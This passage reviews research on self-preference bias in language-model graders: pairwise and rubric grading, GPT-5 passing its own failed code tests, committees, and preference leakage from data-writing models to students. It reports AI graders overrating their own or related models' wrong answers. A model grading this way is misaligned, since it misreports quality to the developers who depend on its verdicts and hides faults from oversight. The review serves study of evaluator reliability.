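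To test their explanation, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs by how much more predictable one answer was to the grader than the other. Four of the six graders they could test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. At equal predictability, most graders treated their own and other models' answers alike. They could not obtain perplexities, the measure of predictability, from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they could not test the explanation on GPT-4, the grader with the largest bias.

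A grader may prefer its own answers both because it recognises them and because they are predictable to it, and it could use that predictability to recognise them. But if predictability alone drives the preference, the grader should also favour a sibling model that writes similarly, and hiding the author's name won't help.

### Warranted and harmful self-preference

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that a program can check, because summaries and casual conversation rarely have one right answer. The tasks are mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions about facts, and programming exercises. Eleven graders from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. The graders judged each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

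Self-preference is *warranted* (Chen and colleagues call it "legitimate") when the grader picks its own right answer over a wrong one, and *harmful* when it picks its own wrong answer over a right one. A grader can score high on both measures because the first is a share of its votes for itself, while the second is a share of the problems it got wrong. Suppose a grader and another model answer 100 problems, and exactly one of them is right on each. The grader is right on 90 and picks its own answer on 88 of those. It is wrong on the other 10 and picks its own answer on 8. Of its 96 votes for itself, 88 are warranted, or 92%. Its harmful self-preference is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

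In the real results, when Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest graders, chose its own answer, it was right about 97% of the time in mathematics and about 85% of the time on factual questions and in programming. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics, 73% on factual questions and 63% in programming. The corresponding figures for the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B were 57%, 54% and 47%. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answers more often, though this trend was weak in programming.

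The 86% figure is an average over seven opponents, and it is less reliable than it looks. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral Small. The five included models with as few as one billion parameters, which would seldom solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B had failed. The five scores of 100% therefore probably come from very few problems.

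Chen and colleagues also found that harmful self-preference in mathematics decreased when models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. It fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 71% to 56% for the larger Qwen2.5-32B.

### Poor grading that looks like favouritism

By definition, harmful self-preference occurs only on questions the grader answered wrongly. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, and would then choose wrong answers whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how much of the apparent favouritism this inability explains.

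Suppose a grader calculates 17 × 24 as 398. Another model gives the correct answer, 408, and the grader assigns a 60% probability to 398 being the better answer. Roytburg and colleagues then replace 398 with a third model's wrong answer, 418, and compare that with 408. If the grader gives 418 a probability of 50%, its excess preference for its own mistake is 10 points. On a second question, the grader might give its own wrong answer 40% and another model's wrong answer 45%, an excess of −5 points. The average excess over the two questions is only 2.5 points. The grader gives its own wrong answers 50% on average, which looks like serious favouritism, but 47.5 points of that are ordinary bad grading, because it gives other models' wrong answers the same amount.

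The researchers applied this baseline to the tasks from four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. On average, poor grading accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* calculates this figure as a share of the measured preference, although its plain-language summary presents it as a share of reported instances. The figure ranged from about 47% for Qwen2.5-32B on open-ended instructions to more than 100% where the excess over the baseline was negative.

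Of the 54 combinations of grader and dataset, 28 still showed a statistically significant excess. Chance alone would produce about three at the usual 5% threshold, so some self-preference does survive. Much of it is in larger models answering factual questions:

| Grader | Wrong answers tested | Average probability given to its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
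| Qwen2.5-3B | 173 | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 111 | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66 | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 210 | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 145 | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 109 | 46.8% | 7.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58 | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

The excess grows with model size in both families, so Chen and colleagues' finding that stronger models defend their mistakes more often holds up here, at a much smaller scale. The excess mostly disappears in mathematics, where only two of eleven graders kept a significant one, and each of those two results is based on fewer than 25 wrong answers.

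The excess on factual questions seems to come from the wording or argument of an answer rather than from the grader's agreement with its conclusion. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only answers from other models that reached the same wrong conclusion as the grader, so that a grader that chose option B was never comparing its answer with another model's wrong choice of C. The results were similar, though less precise. The researchers suggest that post-training may give each model a preference for a particular way of persuading.

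The largest reversal came with the news summaries. Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5 to decide which summaries were better, and looked at cases where the grader's own summary was worse. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries *less* than other models' inferior summaries, by 18 to 23 points. This is evidence against strong self-preference in those two models, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The other models' summaries counted as "equally inferior" only because they too had lost to the reference summary. Those compared with GPT-4's came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1, and may have been better. Roytburg and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning them to recognise themselves, so their result doesn't show whether such training makes a model favour itself.

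They also repeated the experiment with written reasoning and found no consistent benefit. In Qwen models, self-preference seemed to increase. These results are compatible with the improvement Chen and colleagues reported. Reasoning can help a grader reject wrong answers from any model, which reduces harmful self-preference as Chen and colleagues measure it, without reducing the extra credit the grader gives its own wrong answers.

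The distinction between favouritism and poor grading matters little to a developer that uses a model to grade itself, because the score rises either way. Errors that the grader shares with the model it grades are a reason to choose an unrelated grader, even if self-preference is close to zero.

### Comparisons between equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to eliminate differences in quality from the comparison. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Three human experts also grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, a sample chosen to include many close cases. Their groupings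 agreed with the score-based classification for 79.8% of pairs.

Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. Yang and colleagues counted how often each model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation. They subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, with 19.3% against 42.2%, or −22.9 points.

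Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. Some of these models were poor graders in general. Yang and colleagues also tested the models on pairs of answers with a large gap in quality, and only thirteen picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of those thirteen, six favoured their own answers, four disfavoured them and three were within 8 points of zero.

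Yang and colleagues write that stronger models are often more biased, but in their data, bias has no clear linear relation to the quality of a model's answers. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was nearly neutral at +2.4 points, while the later DeepSeek-V3.2 was at +22.6. This is compatible with the trend with size in the table above, because that trend appears within two model families and only on questions that the grader got wrong, while Yang and colleagues compare models from many developers on answers that are mostly good. A developer choosing a grader can't infer from either result that a more capable model will be fairer.

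The baseline also doesn't remove a grader's general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, as Yang and colleagues intended. In a pair of answers by other models, either one can be the designated answer, and the grader can choose only one of them. Whatever its taste, the baseline therefore averages half the share of pairs in which the grader chooses consistently. This corrects for sensitivity to order but not for taste. A grader that favors bullet points, and uses more of them than its rivals, would get a positive bias score even if it favored everyone's bullet points equally. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score could mean that it grades its own answers harshly, or that graders in general like its style less than GPT-5 and Gemini do.

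Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the bias in four graders with a strong self-preference. They had each grader choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice as the verdict. The bias fell by 31.5% on average. Most of that came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. Asking the graders to explain their reasoning first worked less well, and sometimes slightly increased the bias.

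### A shared taste for model-written text

To tell whether a grader likes its own text more than everyone else likes it, researchers need a full grid, in which the same models write all the texts and choose among them. Laurito and colleagues published three such grids in 2025. Five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, and each then chose between a model's description and one written by a person. For products, all five usually chose the model's description, and did so much more often than people did.

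*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, October 2026) reanalysed the 21,828 choices to see whether models gave their own text an additional advantage. Suppose model A chooses the model-written description 80% of the time when A wrote it and 70% when B wrote it, while model B chooses it 75% of the time when A wrote it and 65% when B wrote it. Both models choose A's descriptions ten points more often than B's, so A's higher rate for its own text does not show self-preference. The own-model premium is the average rate for models judging their own text, (80 + 65) / 2 = 72.5, minus the average for models judging each other's, (70 + 75) / 2 = 72.5, so in this example it is zero.

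In the real grids, the premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. If a model's choices were unrelated to its own writing, a premium this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The premium was largest for films, at 5.4 points, and slightly negative for research papers. By contrast, the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

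The study had an 80% chance of detecting a premium of 3.4 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. It covers only five models, all released in 2024 or earlier, and the models compared model text with human text, never directly with another model's text. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on the company's business. But the calculations use public data, so anyone can repeat them.

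An analysis that treated every choice as independent would have found a highly significant premium. But results for a given writer and chooser varied far more than the number of choices would suggest, and in one case repeat runs of the same combination differed by 16 points. Adding a few more models would therefore help more than adding thousands more choices by the same five. The same caution applies to other studies that draw general conclusions from many answers by a few graders.

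A shared preference for model-written text could also explain part of the original result with news summaries. All three models in that experiment showed the strongest self-preference when their summaries were compared with ones written by people, which is the pattern such a preference would produce.

### Disagreements about method and substance

Much of the apparent disagreement about the size of self-preference comes from studies using different comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer over a right one in 73% of cases on factual questions. Roytburg and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities instead of counting verdicts and got 62%. The model's preference for its own wrong answers was 19 points higher than its preference for other models' wrong answers. The first two figures describe how badly the model grades its own mistakes, and only the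 third estimates self-preference.

The findings on whether graders tend to favour or disfavour themselves are harder to reconcile. Yang and colleagues report large biases in both directions, while Żatuchin finds almost none on average. Both could be right, because positive and negative biases in individual models would cancel in Żatuchin's average, and the two studies share no models. But some of Yang and colleagues' scores may reflect how much graders generally like each model's style. Their experiment used all twenty models as both writers and graders, so a similar reanalysis could check whether the other nineteen also favour LongCat-Flash-Chat's answers.

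Style seems to contribute to self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested response style as a possible cause on open-ended tasks. According to Żatuchin's literature review, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced the bias by a third to a half. This fits an explanation based on predictability or taste, but it would also happen if models recognised their own work by its style.

It is also unclear how far the preference extends to related models. Żatuchin found no sign that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured each other's text, but a single pair of models is weak evidence. Other studies in the same review report that models favour others in their family by roughly 3 to 12 points.

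The role of self-recognition is also unresolved. Nobody in this line of work has repeated the fine-tuning experiment with a proper control for quality. A better test would be to train a model to recognise its own answers to mathematics or factual questions, then measure whether it votes more often for its own wrong answers while its votes for other models' wrong answers stay the same. If both rose together, the training would have made the model a worse or more confident grader, and recognition would not be the cause.

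## Graders that mark their own answers against a rubric

Graders can favour their own answers even when they mark against a rubric, which should leave less room for favouritism than a choice between two answers because the grader only has to decide whether each criterion is met. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that this bias can persist even when the criteria are precise enough for a program to check. Some graders showed none, while GPT-5 overlooked its own failures in programming about twenty times as often as those of unrelated models.

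### Twelve models and three benchmarks

The twelve models come from five families: three sizes of Gemma 3, two Llama 4 models, three sizes of Qwen 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model did all the tasks and then graded the work of all twelve. In the main experiments, it graded one criterion at a time.

IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. Its criteria are tests, about 5,800 per model, that the model's code should pass. In both cases a program supplies the reference labels.

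HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of part of the benchmark, describes the scoring. An answer gains points for good content and loses them for errors and safety risks, and its total is divided by the most points it could earn. If the positive criteria are worth 10 points, an answer that earns 7 of them but makes an error worth −3 scores 40%. The grader doesn't see how many points each criterion is worth.

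### The self-preference ratio

The *overestimation rate* is the share of failed criteria that a grader wrongly marks as met. Suppose a model's answers fail 50 criteria, and when grading them it wrongly marks 6 as met, or 12%. It does the same for 6% of one unrelated model's failed criteria and 10% of another's, an average of 8%. Its self-preference ratio is 12 / 8 = 1.5. A grader that is equally lenient toward all models has a ratio of 1. Pombal and colleagues leave other models from the grader's family out of the comparison group, because the grader's preference for them would hide some of its self-preference.

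### Results on IFEval

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve graders had a ratio above 1, though seven of those were between 1.03 and 1.12. Qwen 3 235B had one of the clearest results, 1.30 with a 95% interval from 1.11 to 1.48. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but its interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. Its own answers failed only 32 criteria, and it wrongly passed 7 of those criteria. It would have passed about 5 at the rate it wrongly passed unrelated models.

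A ratio close to 1 can also come from a grader that passes nearly everything. Gemma 3 4B approved 141 of its own 143 failures and 96% of unrelated models' failures. Its ratio was 1.03, and it would have been only 1.04 if the model had approved all of its own failures.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, with a ratio of 0.98, but only at its default setting. When the researchers had it reason before grading, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92% and its ratio rose to about 1.6, with an interval that excluded 1. Its grading improved less on its own mistakes than it did overall.

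### A ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench

The differences are much larger in programming:

| Grader | Own failed tests passed | Unrelated models' failed tests passed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 36.1 | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 16.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 15.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 13.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 15.7 | 1.7 |
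| Gemma 3 4B | 13.9% | 9.0% | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 19.9 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 30.4% | 28.1% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | −1.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | −1.3 | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio has an interval from 16.6 to 24.6, yet 97% of its verdicts were correct. Both figures can be true because only 337 of about 70,000 verdicts were on its own failed tests. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would conclude that GPT-5 was an excellent grader and miss the problem.

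GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because its denominator, the share of unrelated failures it passed, is so small. Claude Haiku 4.5 also passed 38% of its own failed tests, but its ratio is only 1.7 because it often passed other models' failed code too. If GPT-5 had passed one percentage point more of the unrelated failures, its ratio would have been about 13, and with one point less it would have been above 40. The gap in percentage points is more stable, and GPT-5 still has the largest gap of the twelve, so the effect is not just a product of the small denominator, though the denominator does exaggerate it.

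The interval is probably too narrow as well. Pombal and colleagues calculated it by resampling individual tests, as if each were independent, but one misconceived program can fail many tests at once.

The effect on GPT-5's score is modest. Its code actually passed 94.2% of the tests, and counting the 128 failures it overlooked as passes would add about 2.2 points. The same kind of mistake adds an average of 0.4 points for unrelated models. A ratio of 20 therefore amounts to less than two points on a leaderboard. But a developer who runs the evaluation to find faults would miss more than a third of them.

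Related models also benefit, though probably by less than the published figures indicate. GPT-5's family ratio is 11.9, and its only relative in the study is GPT-oss-120B. But Pombal and colleagues' direct comparison of the two models implies that GPT-5 passed about 7% of GPT-oss-120B's failed tests, a ratio of 3.7. Averaging this 7% with the 38% for GPT-5's own answers gives almost exactly the published figure, so the family ratios appear to include the grader's own answers, even though they are defined to exclude them.

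### Favouritism or a shared misunderstanding

Shared errors could also explain this result, since GPT-5 both wrote and graded the programs. Suppose a problem asks for the longest dry spell in a year of weather records and specifies that a spell can wrap around from December to January. If GPT-5 misses that detail in both writing and grading, it will mark its program as passing tests that the program actually fails. It would do the same for anyone's program with that fault. But other models make different mistakes, which GPT-5 can detect.

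This explanation requires models to make different mistakes, and there is some evidence that they do. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong in the same way. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues had 21 models check solutions to mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and their own model families, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Checking also helped less when the checker's and solver's solutions were more similar. A shared misunderstanding would produce this pattern, though the study did not test programming.

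On the programming tests, GPT-oss-120B marked 20% of its own failed tests as passed, but at least 30% of GPT-5's, or about 40% if the family ratios include the grader's own answers. A preference for its own work can't explain the higher rate for GPT-5. Either GPT-oss-120B favours its model family, or GPT-5's mistakes are particularly hard for it to detect.

Strong models' mistakes are harder to spot in general. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were on programs that the twelve graders judged with less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's. Pombal and colleagues tried to control for this in two ways. When they compared programs of similar difficulty for the graders, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two groups with the most reliable estimates. When they used only tests that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed, the ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (interval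 3.1 to 12.8) and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B (6.5 to 39.0). Difficulty therefore explains only part of the result. But two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and GPT-5 as a grader may share only the misunderstanding that made its own program fail.

The best evidence for favouritism comes from self-recognition. The researchers asked the nine graders with downloadable weights, which did not include GPT-5, whether they had written each program. The combined ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. Favouritism would explain this difference, but so would a shared misunderstanding, because a program that solves a problem the way the grader would solve it looks both familiar and correct. The nine graders' ratio was still 1.48 among the programs they found most predictable, which is some evidence that predictability is not the full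 explanation.

A shared misunderstanding explains the programming result at least as well as favouritism does. It also fits the much smaller effect on IFEval, where instructions such as "no commas" are hard to misunderstand. The control that Roytburg and colleagues used for factual questions could distinguish the two explanations. GPT-5 would grade other models' programs that produce the same wrong outputs as its own. If it passed 38% of those failures too, favouritism would explain none of the result.

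### Medical answers

A program can't check most HealthBench criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five large graders, one from each family, as the reference. GPT-5 again had the highest ratio, 1.54 (interval 1.44 to 1.64), followed by Gemma 3 4B at 1.16 (1.14 to 1.17).

The Llama and Claude models did not favour themselves. Their ratios were 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.80 for Scout, 0.90 for Haiku and 0.93 for Sonnet. The Llama result is robust, but Haiku's depends on the comparison group. Against models whose answers were about as good as its own, Haiku's ratio was 1.13 (1.09 to 1.18).

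The researchers measured how much this changes a model's score by taking the difference between each grader's score and the reference score, then subtracting the grader's average difference over all twelve models. The subtraction matters because graders differ widely in strictness. For example, in *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, GPT-5 marked HealthBench criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than physicians did.

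On this measure, Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6, which Pombal and colleagues describe as about 4. Gemma 3 4B also lowered GPT-5's score by 12.5 points. GPT-5 leads Gemma 3 4B by 23.5 points in the reference scores, so the two would score about the same with Gemma 3 4B as the grader.

Only part of this overrating is self-preference. Some graders from other families also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by up to 4.9 points, and the two Claude models overrated GPT-5 by 1.0 and 1.9 points. GPT-5 still overrated itself by about three points more than the Claude models did, which would be enough to change the order of closely ranked models.

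The effect also depends on the subject of the criterion. In a regression on 211,872 verdicts, judging its own answer raised a grader's odds of overestimating 2.2 times as much for criteria about emergency referrals as for criteria without a theme (interval 1.2 to 3.9). The figure for global health was similar. The estimate for communication was 6.5, but it was very imprecise (interval 1.1 to 38). Criteria that describe a fault, and so deduct points when met, increased self-preference by only about 8%. An earlier analysis had found more bias on very short and very long criteria. The regression found no effect of length, but it tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed this pattern.

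Pombal and colleagues suggest that self-preference affects emergency referrals because they require more subjective judgement, but data on physician disagreement make this doubtful. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 25.8% of emergency-referral cases, only slightly more than the 22.5% overall. They disagreed most, in 30% of cases, about whether an answer should seek more context, but the regression showed no clear increase in self-preference there.

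### Majority votes as a reference

A majority vote can be wrong, and graders from different companies often make the same mistakes. On IFEval, all twelve models failed the same five criteria, so the correct verdict on all 60 answers was "not met". The largest grader from each family agreed with the others on these answers at 0.31, where 0 is the chance agreement expected from independent mistakes and 1 is perfect agreement. This means that they tended to pass the same failures.

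The voters also belonged to the families under study. GPT-oss-120B appeared neutral on HealthBench, with a ratio of 1.00, because its own vote counted toward the reference. When the researchers left out each grader's family, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose to 1.26 and GPT-5's rose to 1.67.

Comparisons with physicians help indicate how far such votes can be trusted. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared the majority verdict of five graders from three companies with the physicians' majority on 799 HealthBench items. The graders' majority had a *macro F1* of 0.681, a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and on which a perfect grader scores 1. Physicians are an imperfect standard, since they agree with each other only about as well as HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with them.

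Physicians' labels help measure a grader's bias toward its own answers only if the calculation uses them. For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark five models' answers to 3,800 medical questions. When the models graded, four of the five passed their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than graders from other families did, while Qwen3-4B passed its own 4 points less often. But this comparison doesn't use the physicians' labels to subtract each grader's general leniency.

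### Committees and disputed criteria

Pombal and colleagues also tested a committee made up of the largest grader from each of the five families, with GPT-5 representing OpenAI. The committee's majority verdict replaced the individual one, and the researchers calculated the ratio for each member's answers again:

| Member | IFEval, alone | IFEval, committee | LiveCodeBench, alone | LiveCodeBench, committee |
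|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |

None of the changes on IFEval was statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, four of the five changes were, and GPT-5's ratio fell by almost 80%. The committee still missed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models (interval 3.6 to 4.7).

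GPT-5 can't have caused this remaining bias alone. It has one vote, so at least two graders from other companies must have marked each of these failed tests as passed. Its mistakes are therefore hard for those graders to see too, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for this part of the effect. The committee was also unusually good at catching failures by Gemma and Llama, which lowered their ratios to less than half. A committee can replace one grader's bias toward itself with a general advantage for whichever model makes the subtlest mistakes. Running the code would avoid both the bias and this advantage.

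Developers can also remove the criteria that graders disagree about. When Pombal and colleagues did this on IFEval, the average ratio fell. But removing criteria also changes what the test measures, and it keeps any criterion on which all the graders make the same mistake. Han and Kim instead had a model rewrite the disputed criteria. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the graders rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Disagreement can show a developer which criteria need attention, but someone still has to find out which grader is right.

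### Grading formats compared

Pombal and colleagues compared four grading formats, using the same IFEval criteria and the nine graders with downloadable weights. The graders judged one criterion at a time, judged all of an answer's criteria at once, gave each answer one overall score, or chose the better of two answers. Pairwise comparison produced much more self-preference than the other formats. The researchers suggest that seeing another model's answer beside its own helps a grader recognise its own.

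Rubrics had no clear advantage over direct scores. However, the direct score in this experiment was the fraction of listed criteria that the answer met, such as 2/3, which is much more constrained than a general mark out of ten. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary direct score would do as well as a rubric, but it suggests that listing the criteria may matter more than giving a separate verdict on each. Judging one criterion at a time led to slightly more bias than judging them all together, perhaps because a narrow question makes a failure easier to excuse.

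Even with a rubric, a grader biased toward its own answers can affect a ranking, usually by rating a losing answer as a tie. When GPT-5 overrated its own IFEval answer and that answer should have lost to another model's, it rated the two as equal in 97% of cases and its own as better in 3%.

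## Graders related to the source of a model's training data

A grader can favour a model's answers even if the grader wrote none of them. Developers often train one model, the *student*, on text that another model wrote, and the student picks up some of the writer's habits. If the writer or a related model later grades the student, it may reward those habits as if they made the answers better. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) compare this to data leakage, where test questions appear in the training data. Preference leakage can occur even when the questions are new to the student, because the student has learned habits the grader favours rather than the answers themselves.

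Li and colleagues describe three ways the data writer and the grader can be related. They can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, meaning a developer fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's outputs. Or they can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT, and share much of their architecture and pretraining data.

### How much the grader changes the result

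GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. They used the raw pretrained versions because the chat versions may already have learned from another model. The three models that wrote the training data then compared pairs of trained models with the same base model and picked the winners on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

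Suppose student A learned from model a and student B from model b. Let W(A, a) be the percentage of comparisons that A wins when a is the grader, and let M(A) be the average of W(A, a) and W(A, b). The leakage score is

½ × [ (W(A, a) − M(A)) / M(A) + (W(B, b) − M(B)) / M(B) ]

On AlpacaEval, the Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's answers beat the Gemini-trained one in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o graded and 36.8% when Gemini graded. GPT-4o's figure is 9.15 points, or 19.9%, above the average of the two graders' figures, 45.95%. The Gemini-trained student won 63.2% of comparisons when Gemini graded and 44.9% when GPT-4o graded, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%.

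When the students are evenly matched, the score is close to the difference in points between the win rates the two graders give a student, here 18.3. Both graders see the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't cause this gap. But the score doesn't show how much each grader contributes to the gap or which grader is more accurate.

| Graders and data writers | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
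|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

These scores are averages over the two benchmarks. The three highest all involve Gemini. When three people compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, their verdicts also suggested that Gemini had the strongest bias toward its own students and Llama the weakest. The score for GPT-4o and Llama could be near zero because the two prefer similar answers. Each would then favour the other's student about as much as its own, and the score would not reflect that bias. The scores also depend on how the grader's instructions are worded. Rewording them raised the Arena-Hard score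 for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students from 28.7% to 38.7%.

### Relatedness, data share and training method

Li and colleagues studied the three kinds of relatedness only with GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral students. That combination had the highest score of any Mistral pair, so the figures below are probably higher than they would be for graders in general.

| Relation between data writer and grader | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
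|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, a Mistral student that had learned from GPT-4o wrote a new set of answers, and a fresh copy of Mistral learned from those. That copy never trained on GPT-4o's own text, but the leakage was nearly as strong as with direct training.

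Belonging to the same model family had a weaker effect. The same-series graders were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the different-series graders were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are also weaker models. Random grading would give a leakage score of zero, so part of the drop to 2.8% may reflect noisier grading.

The researchers kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the model-written data and filled the rest of the 30,000 examples with human-written answers or answers from a mixture of other models. The leakage score rose with the share kept, and there was no clear threshold below which the leakage disappeared.

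Leakage depended heavily on the training method. It averaged 23.6% when students learned to imitate the related model's answers, but only 5.2% when they first learned from human-written answers and then from the related model's choices between pairs of answers. When students were given a few of the related model's answers as examples in the prompt but weren't trained on them, the score was −2.7%.

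A grader may pass on a trait through its scores alone. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with a grader that has an implanted love of an animal, such as elephants. The grader scores a student's lists of invented words or numbers, and the student trains on those scores. A second student trains with a grader that loves a different animal, which helps separate the effect of the trait from other changes during training. The paper reports that traits do pass from grader to student this way. Preferring an animal is very different from preferring certain kinds of answers, but the experiment suggests that a developer can't rule out leakage just because the student never read the grader's text.

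### Leakage without recognition

One proposed cause of self-preference is that graders recognise their own text. In preference leakage, the text comes from the grader's student instead. When Li and colleagues showed graders two answers and asked which came from their student, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. Guessing would give 50%. Llama's result is too low for guessing and may mean that it usually mistook another model's student for its own. When the graders saw one answer at a time, their accuracy was between 41% and 53%.

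But the students' answers did differ in detectable ways. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained as a classifier, correctly identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A grader could respond to the same differences without recognizing their source, so failing the recognition test doesn't show that it ignores them.

Some of these features are matters of style and formatting. The researchers had another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the students' answers to remove one or the other, and a substantial part of the leakage remained. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing stylistic habits cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, either change cut it from 18.8% to about 14.5%.

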